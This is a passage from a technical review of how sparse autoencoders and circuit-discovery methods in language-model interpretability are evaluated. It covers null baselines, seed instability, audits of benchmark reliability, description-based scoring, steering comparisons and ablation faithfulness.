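Absorption affects features that form a hierarchy. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover features without a hierarchy. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features, and made each synthetic activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and average sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

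When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, while TopK found 99.9%. In a second, more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%.

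Almost all the features that the SAEs found were among the most common. The experiment's frequency distribution implies that the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the rarest half for less than 1%. A feature's strength did not depend on its frequency, so missing the whole rare half would add very little to the squared error.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's better result to its stricter limit. TopK must rebuild every input from at most 20 latents, while the other designs can use more latents on some inputs and fewer on others, which leaves more room for alternative solutions. They also think TopK's advantage comes from the simplified setting, because it did not reappear in their tests on real activations.

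The limit also has to suit the data, and reconstruction error does not help developers choose it. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on a synthetic network that packed 22 features into 8 dimensions.

| Active latents (k) | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |

The SAE with the lowest reconstruction error recovered the fewest features, so choosing k by that error would have selected the worst dictionary in the table. An SAE that can use 13 latents to rebuild 8 numbers can do so accurately without learning the right directions.

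Two points favour explained variance. Korznikov and colleagues added no noise to their synthetic activations, so the planted features could in principle reconstruct them exactly, and the 71% explained variance was well short of that. However, a single-step encoder may be unable to get much closer when 3,200 directions overlap in 100 dimensions. They also ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic test with correlated features. With 20 active latents, explained variance ranked the designs in the same order as feature recovery did, from TopK at 0.90 to Matryoshka at 0.77. Explained variance can therefore give some indication of which SAE is better, but it was a poor guide to how many features an SAE had found. BatchTopK had an explained variance of 0.80, but the cosine similarity between the planted features and their closest latents averaged only 0.32.

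These recovery figures may still be too high, because they are based only on decoder directions. Bal also checked whether the matched latents activated when their features were present. In a badly trained SAE, 17 of 22 matched latents never did, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained one. Some of these failures arose because the network had stored pairs of features in opposite directions. Bal's comparison ignored sign, so it matched both features in a pair to the same latent, which can be active for only one of them.

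### Comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones

Real language models come with no list of true features. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether standard tests on these models could distinguish a trained SAE from one whose key parts were random. In one training run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, close to its final 0.86, while most decoder directions had hardly moved from their random starting points. This suggested that an SAE could score well without finding new directions, so they built three null baselines to check.

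- *Frozen decoder.* The decoder directions are random and fixed, and the encoder trains normally.
- *Frozen encoder.* The encoder directions are random and fixed. The thresholds and the decoder train normally.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* Everything trains, but each decoder direction has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They compared these with ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They measured explained variance and ran two tests from SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE benchmarks. The probing test picks the latent that best separates texts with and without a concept, such as a profession or a sentiment, and measures how accurately that latent alone identifies the concept. Guessing scores 0.5. The editing test copies latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan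 but still answer that people there speak French. The score averages the success rates for changing the intended fact and for preserving the others. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents.

| Model and SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12: fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
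| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16: fully trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored nearly as well as the fully trained SAE (0.88 against 0.90 on Gemma-2-2B) when a language model predicted a latent's activity from a written description. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that passing the standard tests does not show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

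The second conclusion is better supported than the first. The summary reports baseline scores of 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, but the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline matched the trained SAE throughout. Across 30 comparisons covering different models, layers and designs, the trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so the remaining cases may include real differences too small to detect.

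Some of the results are also close because the editing test is weak. An edit that does nothing would change no facts and preserve all the others, for an average score of about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy at chance, but still scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained SAE scored only slightly higher, at 0.533. The scores at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B are also between 0.49 and 0.51, so the editing test distinguishes the SAEs only at layer 12.

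The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. The frozen-decoder SAE has a fully trained encoder, which determines when latents are active, and the probing score depends only on when they are active. The SAE's decoder directions were drawn at random from a distribution fitted to real activations, so they also carried some information about the data.

The soft-frozen decoder has considerable freedom even though each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction at that limit is 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times any perpendicular unit direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out an exact match, but a latent can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature. This is a strong resemblance, since two random directions in 2,304 dimensions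 typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

The scores suggest that the learned part matters. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the editing score was 0.562 when decoder directions were fixed at the same kind of random starting point, and 0.728 when they could move until their cosine with the starting direction fell to 0.8. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a perpendicular component of at most 0.31, the score was still 0.681. Most of the improvement over an edit that does nothing therefore seems to come from a fairly small learned adjustment.

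The frozen encoder is the cleanest baseline for probing because its latents respond to random directions and only their thresholds are learned. It reached 0.638 on Gemma-2-2B, well above the chance level of 0.5. Picking the best of 73,728 random latents for each concept finds a partial match for many concepts, even though no latent was trained to represent them. A trained SAE's 0.721 should therefore be compared with 0.638 as well as with 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues recommend reporting the gap between trained SAEs and such baselines for every new design. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

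### SAEs trained on random networks

Another null baseline randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the original models and on several random versions. In one, they replaced every parameter with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they did the same but kept the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. A third version used the models as they were before any training. As a control, they ran the trained models with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input vector each time it appeared.

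For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model described when the latent was active and then used that description to judge new examples. In the largest model, the description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and random versions. The gap in description scores was wider in the smaller models. Loss recovered was uninformative because a random model predicts the next token badly with or without an SAE.

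Many of the descriptions were probably correct. For example, one latent from a random model was active on the word "tasks", and its description mentioned tasks and responsibilities. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network can pass on structure already in the text. If the input to a layer is x = Fs, where F is a list of directions and s has only a few non-zero entries, multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WF)s. The directions change, but the same few entries of s are non-zero, so an SAE could find them in the output too. The control supports this explanation, because scores fell to about chance when words no longer had consistent embeddings. Experiments with small random networks suggested that such networks may also make their inputs look sparser than they were. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

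Other researchers responded similarly. One commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepted the results, attributed them partly to the procedure that writes and scores the descriptions, and was unsurprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

The SAEs did differ in a way that the average scores did not show. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some latents responded to many different words but still had descriptions that predicted their activity well. In random models, most latents responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. A good description score is therefore evidence that a latent responds to something in the text. To claim that the latent reflects something the network learned, a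 researcher would also need to show that a random network does not produce a similar one.

### Different starting points, different latents

If SAEs recovered a network's true features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same layer of a small Pythia model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the seed, which sets the random starting parameters. Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them one-to-one with an algorithm that maximizes total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

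Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. Across nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had good descriptions, so each run had missed interpretable latents that another run found. Agreement was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, and it fell as dictionaries grew. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also found less agreement in larger dictionaries. It matched 91.8% of latents in a dictionary of 512 and 54.5% in one of 32,768, although the larger SAE also had twice as many active latents.

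Reconstruction scores hardly reflect these differences. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens. Those trained on 5 million came close to the 500-million-token SAE on loss recovered. For one BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, however, only 2% of the latents strictly matched those of the 500-million-token version after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. The fair baseline for these percentages is the agreement between two full-length runs, which would also be below 100%.

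Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the language model GPT-2, varying only the starting parameters, and found that a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs on average. Roughly half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. Their matching rule looked only at decoder directions and their dictionaries were half the size of Paulo and Belrose's, which may explain part of the difference. The unstable latents mattered much less to the reconstruction than the stable ones, and removing them changed explained variance only slightly, even when they removed four unstable latents for every stable one.

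Taken together, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. But each SAE divided the region differently, as one can draw different pairs of axes on the same sheet of paper. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with planted features. Those confined to a shared plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the others reappeared almost always. A claim about such a region as a whole may be well supported even when a claim about any single latent in it is not.

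Agreement between seeds, unlike the description scores, also distinguished a trained model from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply, although the descriptions could still score well. But such agreement shows only what Campbell and Fiske would call reliability. Every run minimises the same loss, so if the loss favours a merged latent for "short", the runs may all learn it. The L1 SAEs that agree best with one another are under the same pressure towards absorption as the rest.

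Gerasimov and colleagues then built new SAEs from the latents that recurred most often across seeds. After brief further training, these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. Because their latents were selected for agreement between seeds, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the latents are right.

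## Benchmarks meant to test sparse autoencoders from outside their training loss

Researchers also need tests that play no part in building an SAE. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) assembled such tests in *SAEBench*, now the standard benchmark for new SAE designs. They ran it on more than 200 SAEs and found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably bring better results on the other tests. For example, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on most tests of whether latents match concepts and keep them separate.

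### What the tests measure

Besides loss recovered, absorption and a test of removing knowledge from a model, SAEBench has five main tests.

- *Sparse probing.* This is the probing test that Korznikov and colleagues used, extended from one latent to the k latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without a labelled concept. Researchers train a simple classifier on those latents alone.
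- *Spurious correlation removal (SCR).* Researchers train a classifier to recognise a profession from data in which, say, all the doctors are men, so it can succeed by reading gender. They ablate the N latents most associated with gender and measure how much accuracy returns on balanced data. If the biased classifier is 60% accurate, one trained on balanced data is 95% accurate, and the ablation raises the first to 74%, the score is 14/35, or 0.40.
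- *Targeted probe perturbation (TPP).* Researchers train a classifier for each of several professions, then ablate the N latents that matter most to one of them. The score is that classifier's drop in accuracy minus the average drop of the others. Drops of 20 and 5 percentage points give 0.15.
- *RAVEL.* Korznikov and colleagues also used this test, which edits one fact about a city and checks that the others survive. A trained mask selects which latent values to copy from another city.
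- *Explain-then-predict scoring.* One language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description. Another uses the description to predict which of a new set of texts activate it, and the score is the share it gets right.

None of these scores is part of the training loss, and all but the last depend on labels that people supplied. They differ in how much of the SAE they test. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, showed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a published SAE, so that each latent was active on the same texts as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Chanin also built a random SAE with the same average number of active latents.

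| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (k = 5) | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets (k = 5) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Explain-then-predict | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR (N = 10) | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP (N = 10) | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Probing and explain-then-predict scoring use only the encoder, so a high score on either is no evidence of what a latent contributes to the network's computation. SCR and TPP also use the decoder, but they measure the result with a classifier instead of running the language model on it. RAVEL runs the model on the result, so it is the furthest of the five from the training loss.

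### Auditing the tests

A test can be independent of the loss and still be too noisy to use, or measure the wrong thing. Chanin, who also co-wrote SAEBench, checked for both problems. The simplest check was to run each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so that any difference between the scores was noise. Chanin then used the standard deviation s of the five scores to calculate how much the scores of two SAEs, each tested once, must differ for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. With five runs, this is about 3.93 × s.

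| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets (k = 1) | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing (k = 1) | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Explain-then-predict | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR (N = 10) | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP (N = 50) | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

At its standard setting of N = 10, TPP averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010. The smallest reliable difference is therefore about 0.039, which is larger than the average score. RAVEL's noise is low partly because its score averages two halves, one for changing the intended fact and one for preserving the other fact. Each half had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, so one must have tended to rise when the other fell.

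#### Known features

Chanin needed SAEs of known quality to find out whether the tests measure the right thing. They came from the synthetic benchmark in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which was designed to resemble a language model more closely than earlier toy examples. It has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Two children of the same parent are never active together. Some features are hundreds of times more common than others, and some tend to occur together. Each synthetic activation is the sum of the directions of the active features (34 on average), each scaled by the feature's strength, plus a constant.

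The benchmark scores an SAE in two ways. *Direction recovery* pairs decoder directions with planted directions and averages their cosine similarities. *Activity recovery* treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and reports the F1 score, which is high only if the latent is active nearly every time the feature is present and rarely otherwise.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on both, with a best F1 of about 0.88, although their explained variance was poor. Korznikov and colleagues had found Matryoshka SAEs worst on this benchmark, but with only 20 active latents. With so few, many of a Matryoshka SAE's latents never activate, which may explain the difference. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but recovered the features poorly. They choose latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the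 next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, the other designs reconstructed the activations less well. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed them better but recovered the features less well, because their more flexible selection could exploit accidental overlaps between directions.

For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on this benchmark and rewrote three of the tests to use planted features instead of professions and languages. Explain-then-predict scoring needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so Chanin could not check either one this way.

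Sparse probing did fairly well. When the concept was a single planted feature, its rank correlation with direction recovery was between 0.49 and 0.76, depending on k. TPP's was −0.03 at N = 10. SCR's was 0.65 at N = 10 but −0.64 at N = 500, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin also built a perfect SAE by hand from the planted directions and their true activations, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR at its standard setting. In three altered versions of the synthetic data, SCR's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though each correlation was based on only five trained SAEs.

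The result for probing has limits too. With k = 16, almost every SAE was more than 99% accurate on single features, although direction recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the test could hardly separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. At that setting, the test's correlation with activity recovery was −0.22. Chanin uses a lenient standard, counting a test as successful if it tracks either measure of recovery. The planted features are also the kind that SAEs are designed to find, and a real network's features may not be.

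#### Scores during training

Chanin also followed four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B through 1.5 billion tokens of training. TPP scores for all four fell as training went on when N was 50 or more. SCR scores for both BatchTopK SAEs fell even at N = 10. Chanin concludes that nobody should use either test to compare SAEs.

A falling score alone would not justify that conclusion, because the argument assumes that training improves an SAE, and an independent test should be able to show otherwise. If researchers kept only tests whose scores improve as the loss falls, they would be selecting for agreement with the loss. The verdict on TPP and SCR is sound because the evidence from planted features also counts against them.

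The last check used a comparison that developers routinely make. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested subsets drawn at each training step, with three seeds for each. For each of 34 metrics, Chanin calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the variant, the training seed, and fluctuation between checkpoints. The variant's share exceeded 20% for only seven metrics. In simulations with pure noise, it exceeded 20% less than once in 1,000 trials.

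| Metric | Share of variation due to the variant |
|---|---|
| Latents that are ever active | 78% |
| Cosine similarity of reconstruction | 40% |
| Explained variance | 39% |
| Mean squared error | 39% |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets (k = 1) | 27% |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets (k = 5) | 25% |
| RAVEL | 25% |

Chanin classes the top four as core reconstruction metrics. Mean squared error and explained variance are the same quantity on two scales, and cosine similarity is closely related. The other metric, the share of latents that are ever active, does not strictly measure reconstruction, but developers often add a term to the loss to keep latents from becoming permanently inactive. The most precise metrics are therefore the least independent of the training objective, and a developer who needs a clear winner will be tempted to fall back on that objective.

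That choice can matter. The variant with one subset scored best on all four of these metrics in every seed, while the variant with two scored best on 113-dataset probing with k = 5. (A random ranking would put the same variant first in all three seeds one time in 16, so the disagreement is at most suggestive.) Most of the other metrics did not clearly identify a best variant. On nine of the 34, a different variant scored best in each seed, which is about as many as chance would produce.

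The 113-dataset version of probing was the most reliable outside test. Chanin points to two main differences from the original five-dataset version. The newer version averages over more datasets, which reduces the influence of any one of them, and it sets the strength of the classifier's regularisation by cross-validation instead of using a fixed setting. The gain in precision is largest for single latents, where the standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.009 to 0.001. The test still doesn't evaluate the decoder, and it will stop being independent if developers start choosing SAEs by it.

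### Describing a latent and predicting its activity

Explain-then-predict scoring is the usual evidence that latents mean something to people. Heap and colleagues found that it gives SAEs similar scores whether the underlying network is trained or random. The procedure itself also has problems, starting with the examples used to write the description.

Descriptions of a latent are often based on the texts that activate it most strongly in a particular dataset. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites an early warning about this practice from a 2021 study of BERT neurons by Bolukbasi and colleagues. A neuron appeared to stand for different things in different datasets, possibly because it responded to several unrelated things and each dataset contained only some of them. A description written from one dataset could predict the neuron's activity on new texts from that dataset but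 fail on texts from others.

The score also tends not to reflect a latent's failures to activate on texts that contain its concept, such as those that absorption causes. SAEBench's test set combines texts that activate the latent with randomly chosen texts, so a missed case can appear only among the random ones. If a concept appears in one text in 1,000 and the latent misses half of those texts, the chance that ten random texts include a missed case is about 0.5%.

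Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for missed cases directly. For each of 2,061 latents, drawn from about a million in an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, they gave a language model 15 short passages that activated the latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. A latent's *sensitivity* is the share of the new passages that activate it. Of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on explain-then-predict, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

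The new passages might not have been similar enough to a latent's real examples to activate it. To check, people compared passages with the real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They judged 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it. The 6% applies only to the latents that remained after Tian and colleagues excluded those that were rarely active or that often stopped activating when their own examples were shortened. In the largest SAEs, these exclusions removed 79% of latents. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew wider, whereas Karvonen and colleagues had found that explain-then-predict scores generally rise with width.

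The score also depends heavily on how researchers run the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four choices that should ideally matter little: the source of the texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the description. They used four versions of the score on SAEs for two language models. For each, they measured how much of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between latents, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

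Rewording the description made little difference to the version closest to SAEBench's, which scored 0.82 and 0.93 on the two models. But with a new set of examples drawn from the same source, it scored only 0.18 and 0.07. The ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as chance would predict. In every version, the four choices together accounted for more variation than the SAE's architecture did, and often the random draw alone did too. In one version, the draw accounted for 59% of the variation and architecture for less than 7%.

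This is consistent with Chanin's audit, where the same kind of score barely changed between seeds, because Chanin measured averages over 1,000 latents. If each latent's score shifts by about 0.1 from one draw to the next, the average of 1,000 shifts by only about 0.003. A stable average can therefore support a claim about an SAE as a whole, but it gives almost no support to a claim about any particular latent. Safety arguments usually depend on claims about particular latents, for instance that one tracks deception.

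Some of the noise comes from the description itself, but a test can leave it out. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) of the research group EleutherAI showed a judge five short texts, four of which activated a latent, and asked for the odd one out. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from a small language model and averaged 65%. Scores from the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the latents in much the same order as the human scores (rank correlation 0.85). A version that needed less compute, which compared texts by numerical embeddings, agreed much less well with the human scores.

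The odd-one-out test doesn't depend on the choice of explainer or wording, but the other problems remain. The judge still sees only four texts that activate the latent and one that doesn't, so a latent that fails to activate on half the texts about watermelons would pass easily if the four examples were all about watermelons.

### Labelled images and controlled edits

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, trained SAEs on the activations of two image models and compared the latents with concepts that people had already labelled. For each labelled attribute, such as a bird's striped belly, they looked for a set of up to three latents that together were active on the images with that attribute and inactive on the others. The *matching score* is the F1 score of the best set.

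A latent could match "striped" merely because striped birds tend to appear against certain backgrounds. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, for example turning a solid belly into a striped one, while keeping the bird, pose and background the same. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. After this edit, the latents matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. The *perturbation score* adds the net fractions of image pairs in which each happens, so 60% and 50% give 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

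Both new scores were clearly lower for an untrained SAE and for random activations than for trained SAEs, and the perturbation score fell almost to zero. Three existing measures did not reliably separate the trained SAEs from these two baselines. One hardly changed, another separated them on only one of two datasets, and the third gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones.

This is better evidence than most SAE benchmarks provide, because people supplied the labels and the edits test a prediction about new images. But an untrained SAE is an easy baseline to beat, because it lacks the trained parts that let Korznikov and colleagues' baselines score so well. For TopK SAEs on bird images, the matching score improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, while the perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. With more latents, it is easier to find some that fit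 the labels by coincidence, and the edits reveal these false matches.

### Comparisons with simple baselines

Many people want to use SAEs for tasks such as detecting a concept or steering a model's output. Simpler methods can do these tasks too, so researchers can compare SAEs with them on task performance without having to decide what a good latent is.

The natural baseline for detection is logistic regression trained directly on the activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), whose datasets became the 113-dataset probing test, compared this baseline with SAE-based classifiers in conditions that might have favoured SAEs: few training examples, mislabelled examples, and test data unlike the training data. According to Chanin's summary, the SAE-based classifiers did worse in all of these conditions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in 2025 on a safety-relevant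 detection task and announced in the report's title that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

In SynthSAEBench, where features are single directions by construction, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that logistic regression detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAEs. This weakens one possible defence of SAEs, that they do poorly on real networks because those networks may not store concepts as single directions.

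To test steering, researchers increase a latent's activation while the model writes and check whether the latent's concept appears in the text. The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) has a language model give each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them gives zero. SAEs scored lower than both asking the model to mention the concept and steering with the difference between the average activations of texts with and without it.

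Jørgensen and Hansen replied that much of the problem lay in the latent labels AxBench relied on, which a language model had written. They matched latents to tags, such as "baseball", that users had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent separately, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. On several forums, SAEs then came close to the score AxBench reported for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still scored below prompting.

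The reply shows that some latents steer well, and that automatic labels had hidden this. It is weaker as a comparison between methods. AxBench fixes the concepts in advance, while Jørgensen and Hansen chose the concepts that their SAEs matched best and screened out latents with little effect on the output. Prompting also scored higher on their labels than on the original ones, perhaps because theirs were simpler. LoRA might also have scored higher on their labels, but its score came from the original benchmark. Their most interesting result is that removing the output screen made only a modest difference, and latents chosen purely because they were active on the right posts still tended to produce the right topic.

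To test whether the usual interpretability scores predict usefulness, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared explain-then-predict and steering scores across 90 SAEs on three language models. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.30, so the SAE with better descriptions was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. They then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by 53% on average over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation with explain-then-predict scores disappeared. Good descriptions are therefore poor evidence that an SAE can be used to steer a model, and the latents that steer it best need not be the easiest to describe.

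### Discovery without labels

These comparisons favour the simpler methods in one respect, because they start from a known concept. Logistic regression needs labelled examples of the concept, and prompting needs its name. Someone who wants to find out what a model represents, and has no list of candidate concepts, has neither. An SAE needs no labels and returns thousands of candidates for a person to look through. Tian and colleagues list several exploratory uses, including finding unexpected information in a model's activations and exploring its training data.

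Monitoring also requires a higher standard of evidence than generating hypotheses. A detector for harmful requests is dangerous if it misses a tenth of them. A latent that is active on only half of them could still alert a researcher to the concept, and the researcher could then collect examples and train a better detector. A misleading latent wastes time, but it need not lead to a false conclusion if the researcher tests the idea by other means. On this view, losing to logistic regression is a reason not to use SAEs as monitors, but it is little evidence about their value for generating hypotheses.

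The argument is plausible, but the benchmarks in this section provide almost no evidence for it. Sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL all start with concepts researchers already had in mind, so none measures how often an SAE reveals something new. Audits in which teams search a model for a hidden aim come closer to measuring this. Even with a good discovery tool, a failed search would be hard to interpret. In earlier work, Paulo and Belrose found that two large SAEs trained on the same data shared only about 30% of their latents, so a concept missing from one dictionary may still be present in the network.

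## Circuits chosen because the output survives ablation

A list of SAE latents shows what an activation contains, but not which parts of the network turn it into an answer. To find those parts, researchers treat a language model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process each word's activation separately. An edge carries the output of one component to the input of a later one. GPT-2 small, the model that most of this research uses, has 144 attention heads, 12 MLP layers and roughly 32,000 edges. A *circuit* is a subset of the graph that supposedly carries out one behaviour.

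The best-known example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

### Running a circuit on its own

A circuit S amounts to a mask m, with m = 1 for every edge inside it and m = 0 for every other edge. To run the circuit, researchers compute the model layer by layer as usual, but each edge delivers

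m × (the signal computed in this run) + (1 − m) × r,

where r is a replacement. Researchers mostly use one of three replacements.

- *Zero ablation* sets r to zero.
- *Mean ablation* uses the edge's average signal over many prompts.
- *Resampling* uses the edge's signal from another prompt, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names.

Mean ablation and resampling keep information the prompts share, such as the fact that a name should come next. Zero ablation removes that information too, so a circuit whose output survives it must also include the components that determine that a name should come next.

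*Ablation faithfulness* measures how well the circuit's output matches the full model's. A common version is

F(S) = −(average over prompts of KL(p_M ‖ p_S)),

where p_M and p_S are the probabilities that the full model M and the circuit S give to each possible next token. The KL divergence is the sum over tokens of p_M × ln(p_M / p_S). It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the best possible F is 0. If the model gives "Mary" 80% and "John" 20%, and the circuit gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.09 and F is −0.09.

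### How the search uses the score

Researchers judged early automated methods largely by how much their circuits overlapped with circuits found by hand. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) argues that overlap is not enough, because faithfulness is what justifies studying a circuit in place of the whole model. However, the main search methods already use faithfulness, or an estimate of it, to choose the circuit.

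ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, ablating one edge at a time. If the output changes by less than a set threshold, it removes the edge for good. This takes thousands of runs of the model, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once from gradients:

effect of an edge ≈ (r − s) · (gradient of the score with respect to s),

where s is the edge's normal signal. EAP then keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects. One gradient can be misleading when the effect is not linear, so EAP-IG averages gradients at several points between the original and the altered input.

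In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) let the mask take values between 0 and 1 and train it by gradient descent to keep the KL divergence low while using few edges. Edge-level subnetwork probing (Edge-SP) works in a similar way. Both methods train directly for faithfulness, so reporting a high F for the finished circuit is circular validation, even on new prompts. EAP and EAP-IG also choose edges for their effect on the output under ablation, but they estimate that effect, so measuring F is a little more informative because it shows whether the estimates were accurate.

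### Small changes to the ablation

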